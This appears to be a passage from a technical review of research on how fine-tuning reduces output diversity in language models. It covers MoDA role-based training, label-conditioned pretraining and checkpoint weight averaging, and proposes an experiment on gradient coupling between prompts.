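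*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes *MoDA*, a method that trains a model on many prompts. It adds a numbered role to each prompt and rewards a response for differing from those given in other roles, provided that it is good enough. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, up from 18, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. Training shared parameters on many prompts therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. But each role creates a different prompt, so the method partly replaces variety within a prompt with variety across prompts.

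Other remedies change the training data. Springer, Advani and colleagues pretrained models on documents labelled with features such as topic and type of action. During fine-tuning, they trained the models to write responses that fitted given labels but not to predict the labels, which preserved the range of topics learned in pretraining. For one 2.5B-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned and base models. This is good evidence that imitating a narrow range of content causes much of the loss of diversity in open-ended writing.

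Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late fine-tuning checkpoint, which recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and improved pass@1. The averaged model also learned better in later reinforcement learning. These results are harder to interpret, because averaging could reduce overconfidence but would also partly undo any harmful change in the gradients.

No study in this group measured gradient similarity before and after applying its remedy. A direct test would train one copy of a model on a single problem, a second on that problem plus others that favour the same method, and a third on that problem plus others that favour a different method. If all three copies lost the same amount of diversity, the cause would lie within the prompt. If the added problems changed how much diversity the model lost or which method survived, gradient coupling between problems would be part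 of the cause, and tracking the cosine similarity of the gradients during training would show whether the coupling had to grow.
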